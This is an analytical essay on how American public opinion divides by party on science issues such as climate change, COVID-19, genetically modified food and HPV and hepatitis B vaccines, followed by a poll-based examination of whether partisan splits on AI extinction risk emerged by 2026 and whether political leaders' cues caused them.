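American regulators cleared the first genetically modified food, a slow-softening tomato, in 1994, and modified maize and soybeans soon spread through the food supply. Campaigners have called these foods unsafe ever since. Voters in California, Washington, Colorado and Oregon rejected proposals to label them between 2012 and 2014, mostly by narrow margins. Food and seed companies spent heavily to defeat the proposals, while consumer and organic-food groups campaigned for them.

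The public disagreed with scientists more about genetically modified food than about climate change. In a 2014 Pew comparison, 88 percent of scientists in a large professional association said modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37 percent of the public. Yet after more than twenty years, the parties barely differed. In a 2016 Pew survey, about four in ten supporters of each party thought modified foods were worse for people's health than other foods.

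Republican and Democratic politicians rarely gave the public opposing cues on genetically modified food. In 2016 Republican senator Pat Roberts and Democratic senator Debbie Stabenow negotiated a national labelling law, which passed with votes from both parties. Farming states elect politicians of both parties who have reason to protect genetically modified crops.

The gap may also be small because many people have no opinion. William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University found in 2013 that more than half of Americans said they knew very little or nothing about genetically modified food, and a quarter said they had never heard of it. This is the best example of what believers in public drift expect, which is that views stay weak and the parties don't divide. It also suggests that views can stay weak for decades if nobody gives people a partisan reason to strengthen them.

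### Two vaccines with different introductions

Hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV) both spread through sex and can cause cancer, though hepatitis B also spreads through blood. Federal advisers recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants in 1991. Most states then required the vaccine for school, with little public argument, and coverage passed 90 percent. The HPV vaccine reached the market in 2006 amid fierce argument, and six years later only about a third of teenage girls had completed the course.

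In *A Risky Science Communication Environment for Vaccines* (2013), Kahan argued that the HPV vaccine became politically divisive and the hepatitis B vaccine did not because of how parents first heard of each. Health agencies handled the hepatitis B vaccine routinely, so parents learned about it from their children's doctors. Merck, which made the first HPV vaccine, sought fast approval for girls only and lobbied state legislatures to make vaccination compulsory. Many parents therefore first heard of it in political news, as a dispute about teenage girls, sex and the power of the state. Kahan and colleagues had also found in an experiment that balanced arguments about the HPV vaccine divided people by cultural worldview, much as the paragraphs on nanotechnology did.

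Kahan's explanation is plausible, but publicity was not the only difference between the vaccines. Doctors give hepatitis B vaccine to babies, so parents need not think about their children's future sex lives. They give HPV vaccine at 11 or 12, when the subject is harder to avoid. Kahan's group also sorted people by worldview rather than party, so its results don't show how large the party gap was.

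### Five conditions against the cases

Five conditions could explain why some of these issues divided the parties: opposing cues from party leaders, a costly policy that touches existing party commitments, a villain tied to one party, repeated coverage that names partisans, and few messengers whom both sides trust.

| Condition | Climate change | COVID-19 | Modified food | HPV vaccine | Hepatitis B vaccine |
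|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed cues from party leaders | Yes | Yes | Few | Partly, with Republicans on both sides | No |
| Costly policy touching party commitments | Yes | Yes, after the gap opened | Little | Yes, a mandate | A mandate, without a party fight |
| Villain tied to one party | Gore | Trump for Democrats | A company, Monsanto | Merck and a Republican governor | None |
| Repeated coverage naming partisans | Yes, on and off | Yes | Little | In 2007 and 2011 | Little |
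| Few messengers trusted by both sides | Increasingly | Not at first | No | Partly | No |
| Result | Large party gap | Large party gap | Almost none | Split by worldview | Little division for decades |

Opposing cues from party leaders best distinguish the issues that divided the parties' supporters from those that didn't, but the existence of such cues isn't enough. Guber notes that votes in Congress on the environment had always split along party lines, and Krosnick and colleagues describe how officials in George H. W. Bush's administration opposed a climate treaty in 1989 and set off a heated debate in the media. Yet in 1990 the parties' supporters were still equally worried, presumably because most of them didn't know or didn't care which side their leaders were on.

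News coverage helps explain when supporters learned their party's position on climate change. Television stories multiplied in late 1997 as strong partisans moved apart. McCright and Dunlap report that news attention since 2004 had far exceeded its 1997 peak, and the gap between the parties on Gallup's question stayed above 20 points from 2005. But heavy coverage can't explain why the gap grew from zero to 11 points between 1998 and 2001, when climate change had largely dropped out of the news. Supporters may have learned their party's position then from a few prominent people, or from each other.

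A costly policy gives politicians a reason to take sides, but the cost of climate policy did not divide them in a simple way. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution, described in *Conservative Movement's Impact on Climate Change Policy*, that set conditions for joining a climate treaty. Although senators of both parties agreed to guard against the costs, strong partisans in the public moved apart within months. Strong Republicans still supported some regulation. In the survey after the Kyoto debate, 80 percent of them wanted the government to limit air pollution by business, more than the 69 percent who thought the world had been warming.

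COVID-19 fits the cost explanation even less well. Pew first found a large partisan gap over the threat in polling that ended on 16 March 2020, three days before California issued the first statewide stay-at-home order. Most people had yet to bear the main costs of the policy. Those costs may have helped widen the gap afterwards.

The presence of a villain only partly explains which issues divided the parties. Gore may have been one for Republicans on climate change, and school lunches became contentious when Michelle Obama championed them. Critics of modified food had a villain in the seed company Monsanto, but it was not tied to either party. In the HPV dispute, Rick Perry, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered vaccination for schoolgirls in February 2007, and a legislature controlled by his own party overturned the order. Another Republican, Michele Bachmann, attacked him for it in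 the 2011 presidential primary campaign. If people simply opposed whatever the other party's villain wanted, liberals should have led the resistance to the vaccine.

A shortage of trusted messengers looks more like a result of polarization than a cause. In April 2020, about three-quarters of Republicans and four-fifths of Democrats told KFF, a health research organization, that they trusted Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, even though the party gap over the virus was already wide. By September, fewer than half of Republicans trusted him. On climate change, John McCain, the Republican presidential nominee in 2008, supported limits on greenhouse gas emissions, but the party gap in Gallup's polling still widened in the years around his campaign. Hepatitis B gives the clearest support for the idea that trusted messengers prevent polarization, since doctors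 were the main messengers, but nobody was contradicting them.

General distrust of science does not by itself explain why some issues divided the parties and others did not. Oreskes and Conway (2022) see a crisis of conservative trust in science, and say conservatives are especially likely to reject its findings on climate change and COVID-19. But Republicans were no more worried than Democrats about genetically modified food, a subject on which scientists and the public differed widely. If general distrust were enough to divide the parties, Republicans should have been more worried.

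Costs and commitments therefore seem to matter mainly because they lead politicians to take opposite sides. Whether the public follows depends on how many people learn where the politicians stand. This explanation fits the cases best, but there are too few cases to separate five conditions that tend to occur together, and a sixth condition could explain them equally well.

### The issues that nobody studies

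Researchers write far more about issues that polarized than about those that did not. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 20 of 100 new science issues involve a costly policy, and 5 of those 20 divide the parties. A researcher who studies only those 5 will find a costly policy every time and may conclude that costs cause polarization, even though the other 15 costly issues did not divide the parties.

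Genetically modified food and the hepatitis B vaccine help answer this question, but researchers picked them because they made striking contrasts. Kahan has argued that divisive science issues are rare exceptions, and that nobody notices the many others, such as medical X-rays or pasteurized milk. Nanotechnology is another example, since no party took it up after his experiments and it never became a partisan issue. Experiments can show that an issue could divide people, but not how often politicians will make such issues divisive.

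The bias also affects which gaps look permanent. Short-lived splits leave few traces because pollsters stop asking about them. If Krosnick and colleagues had not interviewed people before and after the Kyoto campaign, the 1997 split might have gone unrecorded. Gallup's measure did not show it months later.

### How old were the gaps when they became hard to reverse?

A workable test of whether a gap has become hard to reverse is whether it survives a change in the news or in what party leaders say, though no single date marks the point. By that test, the climate gap was still fluid in 1998, when Gallup's two groups gave the same answer. It was 10 points in 2002, and from 2005 it never fell below 20, through good and bad economic times. By 2005 the gap was about eight years old, counting from the Kyoto campaign, and the public had known of the issue for about seventeen years. In 2010, according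 to McCright and Dunlap, scepticism became a litmus test for Republican candidates, which made it politically risky for leaders to take a different position.

The COVID-19 gap hardened much faster. In March 2020, when the gap was only weeks old, concern rose steeply in both parties but the gap did not narrow. The clearest sign that it had hardened came in August 2021, when Donald Trump recommended vaccination at a rally in Alabama and part of the crowd booed. A rally crowd is not a sample of Republicans, but these were among his most devoted supporters. The division was then about eighteen months old, and one leader could no longer easily undo it. The Danish voters who changed their minds when their parties changed position had not faced a similar run of hostile messages from the other side.

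The dispute over the HPV vaccine eased. By 2022, more than 60 percent of American teenagers of both sexes were up to date with the vaccine, though most of them by then needed only two doses instead of three. Once the legislatures dropped their mandates, most parents presumably heard about the vaccine from doctors again.

Routine childhood vaccines moved the other way, dividing the parties after decades of broad agreement. In 2019, 67 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans told Gallup that it was extremely important for parents to vaccinate their children. By 2024 the figures were 63 and 26 percent. The gap had grown from 15 to 37 points, and nearly all of the change was among Republicans. In December 2025, federal advisers appointed by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby. The vaccine had drawn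 the least attention of these cases, but it became political news 34 years after its introduction.

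## Have Americans begun to split by party on AI extinction, and did leaders cause it?

Supporters can follow their party on a new issue only after its leaders take a position, and leaders were slow to take one on AI extinction. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) found no difference by political identity in support for pausing some AI research. In October 2025, Clearer Thinking's survey still found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. Conservatives worried slightly less than others about inequality and discrimination, issues on which the parties already disagreed.

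Lawmakers also began without party cues on AI. The political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff write that "partisan triggers" can turn an issue like AI into a party dispute. By 2026, several events could have been such triggers. President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, the 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The next day he announced Stargate, a $500 billion venture to build AI infrastructure, which OpenAI backed. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that worrying about safety would not win the AI future.

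These cues were about regulation and investment, not whether AI could kill everyone, and politicians did not divide neatly by party on them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed federal testing of the most advanced AI systems, including for loss of control. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who had served under Obama and Biden, both signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence.

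Democratic leaders sent mixed signals too. In a London speech in November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris acknowledged warnings that AI could endanger humanity's existence, then argued that ordinary harms were existential for the people who suffered them, such as an old man who lost his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm. In 2024, Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic harms from AI, and he signed a milder one a year later.

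### The president calls it a hoax

In September 2026 researcher Jacob Coxon left the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could kill humanity by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and according to Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’: Trump advocates for AI amid ‘doomsday’ warnings*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed.

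Trump responded on 14 September with a series of posts on Truth Social, his social media platform. *Trump* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reprints three of them. In one, he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, no different from the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. In another, he wrote that the people who warned about AI and objected to data centers were "the same people" who had said climate change would extinguish the world. In the last, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the fear of AI was even wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". A week later he repeated the climate comparison and added that the Justice Department would rein things in if necessary, in a post reproduced in Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026).

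The climate post is close to a pure example of what Zaller called a cueing message. It only tells readers who is giving the warning and makes no argument about how AI systems behave. A Republican who has never thought about AI but has dismissed climate warnings for twenty years can apply the same judgement to AI warnings without learning anything about AI.

The cue doesn't fit the facts very well, though. The warnings that week came largely from people who build AI, as Trump acknowledged in his first post when he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant to raise suspicion, but a reader could also conclude that the executives must be sincere. Carl, in the earlier example, trusted investors and discounted academics, so a warning from the head of an AI company might have moved him when the researcher's did not.

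The climate post also grouped opponents of data centers with revolutionaries. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* cites an August survey by the news site Heatmap in which 75 percent of the public opposed data centers in their communities, and adds that the opponents include Republicans. A Republican who has signed a petition against a data center may withdraw her support after reading the post, or she may decide that the president is wrong about the petitioners and perhaps about AI extinction risk too.

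Conservative outlets carried the message with some reservations. A RedState writer agreed that doomsayers are generally wrong, but granted that some concerns about AI were legitimate and that climate change was "not entirely a hoax". A Townhall writer argued that heavy regulation would mostly protect the big companies, but conceded that the public did not yet agree with the administration.

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, took the opposite side from Trump. Earlier in September he had proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which reports on the Politico survey. Sanders is one of the best-known figures on the American left, so his proposal gave Republicans a partisan cue that Coxon's resignation did not.

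### The same question for both parties

The table separates questions about extinction from questions about AI in general. A positive gap means the Democratic side is more worried. Pollsters define the two sides by party, ideology or 2024 presidential vote, and the choice affects the size of the gap. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares liberals with conservatives, and its 2026 figure comes from interviews that ended by 15 September. Pew Research Center (2026) counts independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a survey conducted with The Economist a week after Trump's posts. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center at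 the University of Chicago. The table also includes a general question from YouGov (2026), a poll taken between 31 March and 2 April.

| When | Source | Answer counted | Democratic side | Republican side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | | | |
| 2023 | YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives | −3 |
| February–March 2026 | YouGov | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 46% | 37% | +9 |
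| By 15 September 2026 | YouGov | Concerned about AI causing the end of humanity | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives | +17 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The Blaze, on the Politico poll | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% of Harris voters | 17% of Trump voters | 0 |
| 13–15 September 2026 | The Blaze, on the Politico poll | At least a significant risk of this | 43% of Harris voters | 34% of Trump voters | +9 |
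| 13–15 September 2026 | The Blaze, on the Politico poll | At least a moderate risk of this | 72% of Harris voters | 61% of Trump voters | +11 |
| 9–13 October 2026 | ABC News | High risk of extinction from the growth of AI | 40% | 24% | +16 |
| **AI in general** | | | | | |
| February–March 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the country over ten years | 45% | 38% | +7 |
| March–April 2026 | YouGov | Negative effects on society | 51% | 41% | +10 |
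| June 2026 | Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 56% | 49% | +7 |
| June–July 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center | Negative impact on the country over ten years | 41% | 36% | +5 |
| 18–21 September 2026 | YouGov | The risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | +24 |
| October 2026 | Los Angeles Times | AI is developing "too fast" | About 75% | About 50% | About +25 |

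Americans now split by party on AI extinction, reversing a small earlier gap. The current gap is much smaller than the 41-point gap on climate change in 2010, but somewhat larger than the climate gap in 2001, thirteen years after climate change became prominent.

Earlier polls were less consistent. In April 2025, a University of Massachusetts poll found that 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans were worried. In March 2026, a Fox News poll found that Republicans were more afraid than the average voter of AI taking control. The fear of AI seizing power may appeal to people who distrust large institutions, as many Republicans do.

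The Blaze, a conservative outlet, and *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, from the liberal site Talking Points Memo, both described the Politico poll as showing little partisan difference. That was true of the most pessimistic answer, that destruction was almost certain, which 17 percent of each side chose. But 26 percent of Harris voters chose the next answer down, a "significant risk", compared with 17 percent of Trump voters. This leaves a 9-point gap for the top two answers together. If each candidate's voters made up about 650 of the 2,064 people surveyed, that gap has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it was probably not zero.

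Comparing liberals with conservatives makes the split look wider than comparing Democrats with Republicans, because it leaves out moderates. Pew found that in June 2026, 63 percent of liberal Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, 7 points more than Democrats as a whole. YouGov's 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives would probably be smaller between the parties. Its question about "a technology" did compare the parties, and the gap was 9 points.

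The largest gaps in the table come from questions that imply something about policy. Saying that AI is developing "too fast" comes close to asking for a slowdown, which Trump had spent weeks rejecting. In the same Associated Press poll, about eight in ten adults, including most supporters of each party, thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. So a Republican may want AI kept under control and still not say it is developing too fast.

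### A gap that changed direction

Since 2021, Pew has asked Americans the same question about AI's growing use in daily life, and the results fall into three phases. The table gives the share of each party who were more concerned than excited.

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2022 | 31% | 45% | −14 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| 2024 | 46% | 55% | −9 |
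| 2025 | 51% | 50% | +1 |
| 2026 | 56% | 49% | +7 |

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and the first widely reported extinction warnings, concern rose by 15 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. The gap between the parties barely changed, going from 14 points to 13. Zaller's model predicts this kind of parallel movement when a new subject arrives without opposing cues from political leaders. After 2023, concern rose by 10 points among Democrats and fell by 10 among Republicans.

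The partisan gap on jobs reversed as well. In 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 58 percent of Democrats expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over twenty years. By 2026, the share of Democrats had jumped to 75 percent, while the share of Republicans had barely changed, at 68 percent.

Lasting values alone cannot easily explain these reversals, because people's preferences about markets, equality or authority do not usually change direction in three years. If Republicans had always been disposed to welcome a profitable technology, they should have been the less worried party in 2021. Either party leaders must have changed what they were signalling, or people must have changed their view of what the AI issue was about.

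People might also have changed their political label and kept their view. Among conservative Republicans, the concerned share fell by 14 points between 2023 and 2026. If nobody changed their mind, at least 14 percent of the group would have had to be replaced, even if everyone who left was concerned and none of the newcomers was. If, more realistically, say 70 percent of those who left and 30 percent of the newcomers were concerned, 35 percent of the group would have had to be replaced. Some sorting of this kind probably happened around the 2024 election, but it is unlikely to account for most of the change.

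### Were the posts the cause?

Trump's three "hoax" posts on 14 September came too late to have opened the gap. Pew had measured the reversal in June 2026. In February and March, Annenberg had found a 7-point gap on AI's national impact, and YouGov had found a 9-point gap on extinction by "a technology". YouGov published the 61 and 44 percent figures on AI extinction by 15 September, so nearly all of those interviews must have taken place before the posts.

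The leaders' posts could still have widened the partisan gap. The Politico poll ran from 13 to 15 September, so some people answered before the posts and some after, and most of those who answered afterwards had probably not heard of them. ABC's poll a month later found a 16-point gap, compared with 9 points for Politico's two most alarmed answers. But the questions differ, and one pollster grouped people by party while the other grouped them by vote. If each poll reached about 600 people on each side, sampling error alone could also produce a 7-point difference between two such gaps.

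A modest effect would also be hard to see. If 40 percent of Republicans heard about the posts within a month and one in ten of those stopped worrying about extinction, Republican concern would fall by 4 points. Two polls with 500 Republicans each often differ by more than that by chance. A pollster who had interviewed the same Republicans in August and October could detect the drop more reliably, particularly if those interviews had also covered whether the respondents had heard the president call the danger a hoax.

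Up to mid-September, the share of conservatives concerned about extinction barely changed, going from 45 to 44 percent, while the share of liberals concerned rose by 19 points. If supporters were following their own leaders, conservatives should have moved most, because their leader had spoken most plainly in favour of AI.

It is uncertain when liberals became more worried. If they are about 30 percent of adults, a 19-point rise among them adds nearly 6 points to YouGov's national figure, but that figure was 46 percent in April 2023 and 45 percent in the poll that ended on 2 April 2026. Unless moderates had become calmer, much of the liberal rise must have come between April and September 2026, when the public heard news of runaway AI agents and then warnings from inside the industry. Liberals may have believed those warnings more readily than conservatives did. In that case, some of the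 17-point gap is a recent effect of the kind that fades within weeks when coverage stops.

### Other reasons for Democrats to worry more

One alternative is that supporters of the party out of power worry more about everything, because they trust the government less to handle a danger and are more open to bad news generally. Republicans were the more concerned party in every Pew survey taken while Joe Biden was president, and Democrats overtook them after Trump returned. If this were the whole explanation, the gap between the parties should jump once when the presidency changes hands. The largest movement in Pew's gap, 10 points, did fall between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, but the gap moved another 4 points before the 2024 survey and 6 after the 2025 survey, when the presidency did not change hands. Worry about the other party's government could therefore account for perhaps half of the swing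 since 2023. A Democratic victory in 2028 would be a strong test, since the gap should then reverse again.

Democrats may also have turned against AI because Trump embraced it, and the two explanations are hard to separate. Nicholson found this kind of reaction in his experiments, and Merkley and Stecula found it among Republicans on climate. Trump announced Stargate in January 2025. He signed an order against state AI laws, and in August 2026, according to the New Republic, he called people who opposed data centers "backwards and poor". Democrats who heard all this had a party cue on AI long before September, though not one about extinction. On this account, leaders did cause much of the split, but through their opponents' reaction to them, and the "hoax" posts only tied the existing cue to a particular claim.

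Data centers are a third possible cause, because they have turned AI into a dispute about electricity bills, water and land. Annenberg's two survey waves are evidence against it. Between the spring and summer of 2026, opposition to a local data center rose from 57 to 69 percent among Democrats and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, narrowing the party gap from 18 points to 15. Over the same months, the share expecting AI to harm the country fell slightly in both parties. Talking Points Memo also judged that fear of extinction and opposition to data centers were "two distinct channels" of opposition to AI.

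Data centers may have changed which issues people connect with AI. Annenberg asked about AI's effect on thirteen areas of life. On the environment, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected a negative effect, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points on jobs and 15 on the economy, but only 9 on personal privacy, 6 on mental health and 4 on medical research. The parties disagreed about AI's effect on the subjects they had already disagreed about for decades. As people came to associate AI more with power stations and layoffs than with clever software, it became tied to issues Democrats already worried about more. That could turn a Republican lead in concern into a Democratic one without any leader mentioning AI, and it fits the jump in Democrats' worry about jobs.

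AI extinction isn't part of any of the long-standing partisan disputes, which may be why the Fox and Politico polls found people on both sides among the most alarmed. If Trump's comparison to climate change took hold, the extinction claim would become part of the oldest and widest of those disputes.

Dislike of technology executives is the weakest explanation for a party split. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, a share so large that it must include many supporters of both parties. Distrust could also raise or lower concern about AI, because someone who thinks the executives are reckless has more reason to fear what they build, while someone who thinks they are liars has more reason to dismiss their warnings as advertising. Democrats who dislike the executives for their closeness to Trump could therefore have become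 more worried or less.

Britain provides a partial check on all these explanations. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, published after the same week of warnings in September, shows that concern can rise without an American president to react to. If supporters of different British parties moved together, that would support cues from leaders as the cause of the American split. If the British left moved ahead of the right, as the American left did, differences in trust or values would be the better explanation.

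The evidence suggests that the September posts did not start the gap between the parties. It suggests, more weakly, that Trump's longer association with AI helped cause it. The changes among Democrats since 2024 would be hard to explain if no one in politics had discussed the subject. But Republican concern began to fall before Trump returned to office, and the parties' different worries about jobs and the environment would have divided them somewhat whatever he had said.

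### Who moved most

If leaders' cues divided the public as Zaller described, the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely. Pew's results by ideology are consistent with this. Concern rose from 45 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, but did not change significantly among moderate and conservative Democrats or moderate and liberal Republicans. People who place themselves firmly on the left or right tend to follow politics more than moderates do, so they are more likely to have heard what each side thinks of AI.

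Ideology is a poor measure of political awareness, however. A person can call herself very liberal and never read the news, and many well-informed people are moderates. The same pattern would also appear if people's values shaped their answers and nobody was following a leader, because people at the ideological extremes have the strongest values. To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would have to test Democrats and Republicans on political knowledge and compare the party gap at each level of knowledge. Annenberg reports its answers by party and by how often people use AI, but not by the two combined, and neither measures political knowledge.

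In Annenberg's June and July 2026 survey, 81 percent of Democrats and 72 percent of Republicans said they had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI. The gap had been 5 points in the spring. If Republicans are hearing less about AI, some of the party gap in concern comes from their hearing less bad news, and a message that reached everybody might reduce it.

A gap that was widest among the least informed would suggest that people with little else to go on were following the party label, as they did in Kam's experiment and in the weeks around the Kyoto debate. The label on AI extinction was only weeks old in October 2026, so whichever pattern exists now may not last long.

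### Is the gap likely to stay?

Party leaders divided the public in past science disputes by taking opposing positions, but on AI extinction their positions are only partly opposed. Trump's position is clear, but Hawley and Bannon have taken the danger seriously, so Republicans can hear both views from their own side. In the days around Trump's posts, 44 percent of his voters wanted to pause AI development and 40 percent wanted to continue it. Sanders is the clearest voice on the other side, but the Democratic Party has not adopted his ban.

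Voters have not yet settled on which party would handle AI better. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April, 51 percent chose the Democrats and 46 percent the Republicans, and 13 percent of Republicans chose the Democrats. That question pushed people to pick a side. In the Associated Press poll, which let respondents choose neither party, about four in ten did, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped.

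Sanders has now proposed a costly policy, a bill that would stop the work of some of the country's most valuable companies. In the Politico poll, 58 percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters wanted a pause, a wider gap than on any of the poll's questions about the danger. In the Associated Press poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give high importance to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, both of which a pause could set back. So Republican politicians have reasons to resist the claim that AI could cause extinction, which would justify a pause, much as they did with climate change.

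Democrats can treat Trump as the villain on AI. In the Associated Press poll, 67 percent of all adults disapproved of his handling of it. Republicans have no equivalent yet. The people who raised the alarm in September were technology executives, including Musk, whom many Republicans admire. Trump has tried to give Republicans a villain with his unnamed "Revolutionaries," and Sanders may become one.

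News coverage that names politicians has been heavy only since September, but candidates in the November 2026 midterms were already arguing about data centers, regulation and jobs. People who rarely follow politics learn during campaigns where the parties stand. The debate has few messengers whom both sides trust, since most people distrust the company heads and many trust neither party. Independent scientists might fill that role, although they disagree about how large the danger is.
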